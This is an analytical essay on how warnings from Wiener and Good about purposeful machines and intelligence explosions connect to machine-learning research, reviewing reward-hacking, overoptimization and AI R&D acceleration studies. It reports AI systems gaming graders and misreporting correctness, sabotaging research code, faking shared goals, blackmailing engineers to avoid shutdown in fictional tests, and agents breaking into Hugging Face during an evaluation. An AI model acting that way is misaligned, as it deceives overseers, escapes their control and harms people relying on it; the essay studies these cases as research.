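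The loss in this example is limited because y can't fall below zero. The theorem concerns unlimited losses. It states that for any level of true value, however low, a machine that keeps maximizing an incomplete objective will eventually push people below it, provided that two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, for every level u, the set of possible states with a true value of at least u is closed and bounded.
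- At least one of the omitted features can fall far enough.

A different formula meets both conditions. Let y be a bank balance that can go into debt, and let the true value be −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, again with x + y = 10. The true value is about −0.06 at (5, 5), about −1 at (10, 0), about −32 at (15, −5), and about −1,024 at (20, −10). The machine leaves people worse off as the bank lets them borrow more.

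If the true value were x + y, the first condition would fail. A unit of x would always make up for a unit of y, so the machine could keep maximizing x without leaving anyone worse off. The theorem therefore shows that an incomplete objective is dangerous when people need some of everything, not that every incomplete objective is. People probably do need some of most things they care about.

The proof starts with the set of all possible states whose true value is at least u. Because this set is closed and bounded, one of its states is best by the machine's objective. But the machine can do better by giving up a little of a feature the objective omits to get a little more of one it includes. The state the machine aims for therefore lies outside the set, where the true value is below u. The proof doesn't depend on how the machine searches, so a better algorithm doesn't help.

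Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but include only two of these four goals in the objective. Whichever two they choose, people benefit at first but end up worse off than when they started.

The theorem's weak point is the word "eventually", because the theorem gives no date and assumes a machine that never stops, whereas engineers end training runs and switch machines off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered this, and their findings bear on Wiener's claims about both speed (W2) and purposes (W3).

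In one setup, people look at the world at regular intervals and can give the machine a new objective or turn it off. If the machine might waste resources as well as move them around, the safest plan is to turn it off at once, which gains nothing. If it doesn't waste them, people can do better by giving it the features they care about most at that moment, letting it run briefly, and then choosing again. This is sure to improve matters as long as the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

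In the example with square roots, suppose people check once an hour. If the machine moves one unit an hour, they can stop it at (5, 5), where the true value is 4.47. If it moves nine units an hour, it has reached (10, 0) by the time they first look. Wiener attached the same condition to his warning, which he limited to machines that people can't effectively interfere with. The remedy also requires that the machine not hinder people's attempts to change its objective.

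Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is a machine that doesn't change any feature its objective leaves out. Any gain on that objective is then a real gain. They admit that such a machine is hard to build, because its designers would have to protect many things they haven't listed.

### The same curve in a language model

A chatbot's objective usually comes from people's judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. Those scores are a proxy objective because the reward model predicts people's preferences imperfectly.

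Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimizes too hard for this proxy. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which they called the gold standard. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. Finally, they optimized answers for a smaller model's score and checked how the gold standard scored them.

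In their simpler method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the small reward model likes best. The gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises to a peak at d = α/2β, then falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5 and zero at d = 5. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

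The researchers chose the formula after looking at results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Nobody had this quantitative result in the 1960s. It describes chatbots' answers, not wars, but an engineer can use it to decide when to stop.

The curve looks like the one in the square-root example, though its cause may be different. Some of the shortfall in quality comes from random error in the reward model. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally. Answers that score 2 points above average will then have a true quality averaging only 1 point above the mean. The proxy is too optimistic, but true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues prove this for some common kinds of noise and conclude that their falling curve needs another explanation. Omitted features are one candidate, but the experiment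 doesn't show that they were the cause.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. More surprisingly, a larger language model did not exploit the proxy reward model any more than a smaller one did. This conflicts with a finding by Pan and colleagues, quoted in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), that more capable agents often end up "achieving higher proxy reward and lower true reward" than less capable ones. Gao and colleagues compared only two language model sizes in most of this work, so their result casts doubt on the general rule but does not refute it. The disagreement matters because Wiener's fear depended on machines doing more damage as they improved.

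Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that nearly the same formula fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites Wiener's 1960 article as an early statement of the concern and defines overoptimization as the stage at which true reward strictly falls as proxy reward rises.

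However, engineers can't always count on seeing performance fall. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overclaiming that their answers were correct. In some cases, a model's ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common.

### Reward hacking in large models

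By 2025 companies were training their best models with reinforcement learning on large numbers of programming tasks, with a program called a grader marking the results. A model can satisfy a grader by solving the task or by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collect reports of such exploitation from several companies. One is from METR, an independent evaluator, which found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

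A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also learn to misbehave in more serious ways. MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, gave a model some information about reward hacking and then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic uses. As they expected, it learned to cheat on the tasks. Unexpectedly, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its trainers' goals, and tried to sabotage work, including the code for the study itself. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the problems persisted in tasks where it acted on its own.

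The study goes beyond Wiener's example of a war machine pursuing one wrong purpose, because a narrow fault in the objective also changed how the model behaved on unrelated tasks. The researchers had given the model the knowledge of hacking, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen without that help.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether a model that behaves well is doing what its developers want or only what it expects the grader to reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards good behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model had learned about its grader.

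They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a programming task that it could finish only with that tool.

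The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke it when they had the grader rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was more honest than the other version when its documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, and far less honest when they didn't.

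The reversal matters because in a preliminary version, which described only one party's wishes, the models seemed to assume that everyone else wanted the same. Giving the grader and another party opposing wishes meant that this assumption could no longer explain the results. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests.

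They repeated the o3 experiment with harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of three other parties. Preferences among those three hardly changed, so the shift was specific to the grader. However, the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four sets the team examined most closely. The team also tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. This training raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

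In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and reported that the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces models that side with the grader.

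### Cheating that spreads

In all these studies, the researchers examined one model at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that only code breaking the written rules could pass. An honest agent could still submit correct code, which would fail, or report the fault.

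Agents working alone broke the rules 7 percent of the time. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Vaid found that the cause was an accurate sentence, given only to the teams, saying that the system accepts any code that passes the tests they can see. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, agents in teams with nothing to copy cheated in only 4 of 68 cases. The sentence led to more cheating even though the instructions prohibited it in every case.

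Copying had a much larger effect. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Catching the cheats did not always prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated, perhaps partly because the record showed them a method that worked.

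In networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Other results were more reassuring. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In another experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of companies probably depends on the setup.

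The agents in these experiments were the same whether they worked alone or in a team. Their makers could have tested each agent alone, found little cheating, and still been wrong about how the agents would behave together.

### Why training might favor reward-seeking

Højmark's results don't explain why siding with the grader should become more common as training goes on. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for such questions, describing how training pressures make a trait more or less common in a model's behavior.

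Training can spread a trait through a model's answers in a way that resembles natural selection. Suppose half of the answers show some trait, and a round of training makes those answers 1.2 times as common and the others 0.8 times as common. The trait now appears in 60 percent of answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to small language models. It also uses a simulation to show how a trait spreads when it merely tends to occur in answers rewarded for something else.

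Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of training, a greater variety of tasks favors strategies that work on all of them. If 1,000 practice attempts are all on one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the attempts are split equally among ten tasks, each such trick can earn a reward only 100 times, while working out what the grader wants can still earn one 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

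This complicates the usual fix for a model that has learned a bad shortcut, which is to train it on more varied tasks. But the same arithmetic favors any strategy that works on all of them, including an honest attempt to do what the user wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that reward-seeking has no special advantage over other motives that produce the behavior training favors. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of training on good traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, also carry over to situations outside the training.

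The two strategies earn the same reward unless the grader is wrong. In those cases, the model that tracks the grader earns more. The outcome therefore depends largely on how often graders are wrong and whether developers notice.

### Which of Wiener's claims are now connected?

A general theorem, a measured curve, many experiments and at least one serious incident now support Wiener's claim about wrong purposes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined in, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, though nobody had wanted them to pursue the score in that way.

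Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, notes that some people attribute the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to sloppy security and testing, and others to machines slipping out of control. Both explanations can be true, because better security might well have stopped the agents but would not have changed what they were trying to do.

| Claim | What connects it to accepted knowledge | What is still missing |
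|---|---|---|
| W1: learning machines surprise their makers | Experiments, such as the boat race and Vaid's teams | Very little |
| W2: machines outrun correction | A theorem: Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires a machine that is slow compared with people's reactions | A measured case in which speed itself caused serious harm |
| W3: a machine achieves the wrong purpose it is given | The theorem on omitted features, the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, and the incident at Hugging Face | How much harm to expect outside tests |
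| W4: full intelligence excludes full subservience | Experiments in which models acted against their developers' wishes | Any reason to think this must happen |

W2 required the least additional support, since it already rested on arithmetic in 1960. The theorem guarantees that a slow enough machine will do good but doesn't prove that a fast one will do harm, so it adds less than it may seem to.

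W4 has changed the most. Training now provides a possible version of the step that was missing in 1960, because a model can pick up a habit of pleasing its grader that its developers never asked for. The late version of o3 broke a promise to its supervisor. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which models from several companies, in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. But W4 is a claim about every fully intelligent machine, and experiments on a few models can't establish it. Claude Opus 5.5, which is far more capable than anything Wiener knew of, followed the rules every time in Vaid's tests. So far, only the weaker claim, that an intelligent machine may fail to be subservient, is connected to machine learning.

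### Does this show a risk of catastrophe?

A critic can accept all of these results and still think the danger is small. The boat harmed nobody. Vaid wrote problems that agents could pass only by cheating and planted the first cheat in most experiments. Højmark and colleagues used models without safety training and fed them many false documents, and the blackmail happened in a fictional scenario. When researchers build a test to bring out a failure, finding it shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use or whether anyone would notice.

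Some of the people who run these tests say much the same about the present. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the Anthropic study on sabotage, said in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", meaning they largely do what people want, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

The objection is right about what the evidence covers. The theorem and the experiments support Wiener's mechanism, in which a machine pursues its objective at the expense of what people wanted. A catastrophe would also require someone to put such a machine in charge of something important, and people to be unable to correct it in time. Laboratory tests can't settle whether that will happen, because it depends on what companies and governments decide.

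The objection is weaker as a reason for confidence. Researchers noticed the failures in these studies because they could check the objective against a second measure, such as the gold-standard score or whether the boat finished the race. In the cases that worried Wiener, people would discover the failure only through the disaster it caused.

Good behavior in tests is also less reassuring if a model adjusts to whoever is grading it. Someone who tested only the copy of o3 trained on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it break its promise 9 percent of the time, and might reasonably have concluded that the further training had made the model more honest.

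## What connected Good's intelligence explosion to accepted knowledge?

In 1965 Good could not say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long the next one would take to design. Philosophers and economists later worked out what must be true of those two quantities for his conclusion to hold. By 2026 outside evaluators were trying to measure similar quantities inside an AI company.

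### The argument as a list of premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's argument so that critics would have to say which step they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

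1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Every line is conditional on nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, preventing people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each "soon".

He gave two reasons to accept the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second premise, he pointed out that people can usually improve a program or a learning method once it works. Copying a brain is an exception, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

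Good called the third premise unquestionable. If a machine is more intelligent than its designer by some margin, it should be able to design a machine better than its designer could, by at least the same margin, and that machine should be able to do the same. This works only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

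The thesis could easily be false. Chalmers considered a case in which each generation's percentage improvement is half the previous one, so machines keep improving but never get far beyond where they started. He thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

He replied that small differences in ability among people seem to make large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this shows at most that the returns to ability are high at one point on the scale, and Good's argument holds only if they stay high over many generations of machines.

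Chalmers had a better answer to von Neumann's complaint that calling a machine good means nothing unless you name the kind of problem. The argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a machine build other machines with more of the same ability, rather than a single scale of intelligence. But an explosion in programming might not bring one in science or diplomacy unless those abilities improve along with programming.

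In his reply to the paper's twenty-six commentaries, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis. People who study the economics of research took it up instead.

### How fast does research get harder?

In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a popular version of the argument. He supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work. Once machines do the work, they finish the next doubling in two years, the one after that in one year, then in six months, and the infinite series takes four years. The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In most fields researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

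A simple model includes both effects. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the total research effort that has gone into it so far:

A = Rʳ

The exponent r is the number of times A doubles when R doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple the total to make the software twice as good.

If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort per month is proportional to A. Doubling A requires the total R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

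If the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones take this many months:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 48 | 6,144 |
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 17 | 57 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6 | 0.5 |

With r = 2, software goes through infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. No real machine can become infinitely good, so the model must break down before then, but software might improve enormously first. With r = 0.5, software improves by the same fixed amount every year, even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but in this model it happens only if r is greater than 1.

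This was an advance on Good's 1965 paper, because people can estimate r from records of past research. The table also shows how accurate those estimates have to be. The tenth doubling takes nearly five years if r is 0.8, but four months if r is 1.2.

Suppose the software for a task became 8 times as efficient (three doublings) while total research effort grew 4-fold (two doublings). Then r is 3/2. But if the count of researchers left out people at other companies, and effort really grew 16-fold (four doublings), r is 3/4, and the forecast changes from an explosion to a slowdown. Researchers also had better computers each year, so some of the gains credited to their ideas may have come from the hardware.

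Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reviewed the evidence on how much research effort improves AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers two unknowns besides r: how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, and how far software is from its limits. The two papers are not independent evidence about r, because both rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

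*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for caution. It finds some evidence of increasing returns but calls it highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models probably have the wrong form. It recommends targeted experiments. One commenter doubted that even those would help much, and wanted researchers to study what prevents AI from doing the actual work, such as its need for large amounts of training data.

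### Can software improve without more hardware?

AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers. Eth and Davidson name two possible bottlenecks: training a large system from scratch takes months, and experiments need a lot of computing power. Even brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting if a thousand of them shared one small computer.

The analyst Ryan Greenblatt uses a formula for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, quotes:

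software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI makes labor 10 times as productive and the computers stay the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

Adding this to the growth model makes an explosion much harder to get. With fixed hardware, effective effort grows as A^0.55 instead of A, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the one before. Doublings now get shorter only if r is more than about 1.8. With r = 1.2, which produced an explosion before this change, successive doublings take 12, 14.6 and 17.8 months, so growth gradually slows.

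Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. Improvements in algorithms have repeatedly done this for training runs. If the computing needed per experiment falls exactly as fast as software improves, the same computers can run proportionally more experiments, so the second term of the formula grows along with the first and the threshold returns to 1. For that to happen, researchers would have to keep learning what they need to know about large systems from small experiments. If the ideas that matter can be tested only at full scale, the bottleneck remains.

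The hardware objection is therefore also about how large r must be. It doesn't show that an explosion is impossible, but someone who accepts it would expect one only if r were considerably higher.

### AI that works on AI

By 2025, some AI systems had improved the code that trains AI. In May of that year, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test programs, had made one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. The gain was small and people still ran most of the process, but it was the kind of loop Good had described.

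Much larger effects appeared within eighteen months. Anthropic invited METR, the evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. From August to October 2026, a small team examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team reported its findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

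METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was a combined index of test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

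Including other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. He also points out that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work.

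Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for giving AI so much of the credit. METR was free to publish its conclusions and say that the evidence was missing. This is more reliable than a company's word alone, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

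Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

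### Why twice the progress takes ten times the labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the doubling can be right even if the company's staff are also right when they say that AI makes them many times more productive. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

A model's ability depends on how much computing is used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that computing. If each contributes one unit of progress a year and computing stays at one unit, software has to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Cotra estimates that software progress has to be about two to three times as fast as before, allowing for doubt about AI's share.

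Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' labor and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling or tripling the rate of progress requires labor to become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement rises after several months, to roughly ten times by Cotra's estimate.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve. The match is less impressive than it looks. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey was weak evidence because its sample was small and its questions were coarse and framed in a way that weakened the results. METR's previous research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

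Evidence from outside the AI companies supports this. In a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is one stage of making a product, and the other stages did not speed up nearly as much.

This finding is a strong reason not to infer a research explosion from the amount of code AI writes. It does little to weaken METR's estimate, which came from the abilities of finished models, not from programmers' activity. In both results, a very large increase at one stage produced a much smaller increase at the end, though for Anthropic the smaller increase was still a doubling.

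### How much of the speed-up is AI's doing?

Tadepalli objects more directly that a company whose researchers get faster has a good reason to buy them more computers for experiments, since otherwise they will be waiting for results. If labor and research computing both quadruple, Greenblatt's formula gives four times the progress. Faster researchers with the old computers would have managed only 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when the added computers are counted.

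METR's staff were confident that growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is talking about the computers that run experiments. His argument assumes that Anthropic expanded those in proportion to the help it got from AI. That would be sensible, but outsiders can't confirm it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing and how much of the research AI performs. Such figures from several companies would do much to settle the question.

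The distinction between AI's direct contribution and that of the computers matters for Good's argument, even if AI may deserve credit for both, since the company bought the computers because of AI. A loop that runs on software alone could speed up in weeks, but one that needs more chips at every turn can go no faster than factories can make them and investors can pay for them.

There is a further gap between METR's result and an intelligence explosion. When AI first joins a research team, progress speeds up whether r is 0.5 or 2. The two cases differ only afterward, when doublings get longer if r is 0.5 and shorter if r is 2. One measured speed-up is therefore little evidence of r's value.

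A series of measurements would be more informative. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a speed-up from AI of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November. An r above 1 could produce a rise like that, but so could a company handing more of its tasks to AI during those six months. That process ends when there are no tasks left to hand over. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure as they rise.

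### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated the figure of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from METR's estimates of the total acceleration and of AI's share. The AI Futures Project published the update on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. The update put the real world about five months ahead of "AI 2027", the group's own scenario of rapid progress.

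Their main forecast is when AI will become what they call a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

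They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the growth in staff members' own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November, gives February 2027, though the date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

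The methods' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because several of them depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If Tadepalli is right about AI's share, 1.7 is too high and the dates based on it are too early.

The model also has a poor record of predicting this quantity. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November, and Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why. This is a reason to distrust the model's exact dates, but it is little comfort to a skeptic, because its forecasts were too low. The group's two previous updates had also moved toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one member's date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo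 and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again in August.

### Which of Good's claims are connected?

| Claim | What connects it to accepted knowledge | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| G1: a machine can far surpass every person at every intellectual activity | Chalmers's arguments from the brain and from evolution, and the rapid rise in what models can do | The machine itself |
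| G2: such a machine could design better machines | Present systems already do part of the work of improving AI | A system that does all of it without people |
| G3: an intelligence explosion follows | Growth models that state the condition, and METR's measurement of one speed-up | A reliable value for r, and for how much hardware limits research |
| G4: the machine can tell people how to control it | No theorem, experiment or model | A way to know that its answer is honest |

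G2 has the strongest connection. Samuel had said that people must show machines how, and in a sense they did, by training models on an enormous amount of human writing and code. But his belief that the teachers would have to understand more than the machine looks wrong, since developers can't explain much of what their models have learned. Good's claim was about a machine that surpasses everyone, but it now looks as though much weaker machines can help design better ones. Chalmers raised that possibility in 2010 without being sure that any such machine existed.

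G3 has gone from an assertion to a conditional claim whose inputs people can argue about, which partly connects it to accepted knowledge. Among researchers who accept the growth model, one who thinks r is 2 should expect an explosion and one who thinks it is 0.5 should not, but neither can yet show that the other is wrong.

### Asking the machine

Chalmers's paper contains the nearest thing to an argument for G4. A machine's values are likely to shape those of the machines it designs, so if people give the first machine the right values, it and its successors have a reason to pass them on.

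This has the same form as the argument for the explosion, and the same weakness, because the conclusion depends on what happens at each step. If each machine has a 95 percent chance of passing on its values intact, the chance that they survive ten generations is about 60 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, and the calculation also assumes that the first machine's values were right.

Chalmers also considered a more limited machine that answers questions and has no goals of its own. He thought it might be safer and a useful first step, but doubted that it would last, since people would probably build machines with goals anyway.

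The main difficulty is checking the answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* points out that a weak machine with bad goals might do best by pretending to be benevolent until it is powerful. Its advice about control would then sound just like an honest machine's advice. The o3 experiments make the worry more concrete, since a model that has learned to please its grader may give the advice the grader would like, whether or not that advice is good.

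There is some hopeful evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time in Vaid's experiment, so a machine can at least tell people about a problem it could have exploited. But Vaid had planted the fault, whereas people who ask a far more capable machine how to control it won't know the right answer in advance. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher within about a year, write that companies are "not on track to align" one, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position.

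## Did researchers accept the warnings because of these connections?

According to Stent, biologists took up the idea that genes consist of DNA within months of Hershey and Chase's experiment. If his explanation also fits Wiener and Good, AI researchers should have done little with each warning until somebody connected it to work they accepted, then adopted it within a few years. We can use three dates to test this prediction for the claim that a machine with the wrong purpose will achieve it (W3) and for the intelligence explosion (G3).

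| Claim | First statement | First connection in accepted machine-learning work | Wide uptake among researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3 | 1960 | 1998 | Between 2016 and 2023 |
| G3 | 1965 | 2025, and only in part | Not by 2023 |

The first column gives publication dates. Wiener's 1949 drafts and Good's 1959 lecture came earlier, but using those dates wouldn't change the relevant interval, from connection to uptake.

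W3 was connected to ordinary research on getting programs to learn in 1998, when a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles and Sutton and Barto gave advice about rewarding a chess program. W3 counts as accepted here if most researchers in a survey call the problem important. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) found that 39 percent did in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 54 percent did in 2023. A majority therefore formed some 18 to 25 years after the connection, much too slowly to fit Stent's account.

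Other choices give very different answers:

| First connection for W3 | Years until a majority called the problem important |
|---|---|
| Samuel's program that could not finish off a won game, 1959 | 57 to 64 |
| The bicycle and the textbook, 1998 | 18 to 25 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | 0 to 7 |
| The theorem on omitted features, 2021 | Between 5 years before the connection and 2 years after |

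By a looser standard, researchers accepted the warnings earlier. In a 2016 survey, 70 percent of respondents already called the problem at least moderately important. *Concrete Problems* came out about a week before the survey closed, so it can't have influenced many of their answers.

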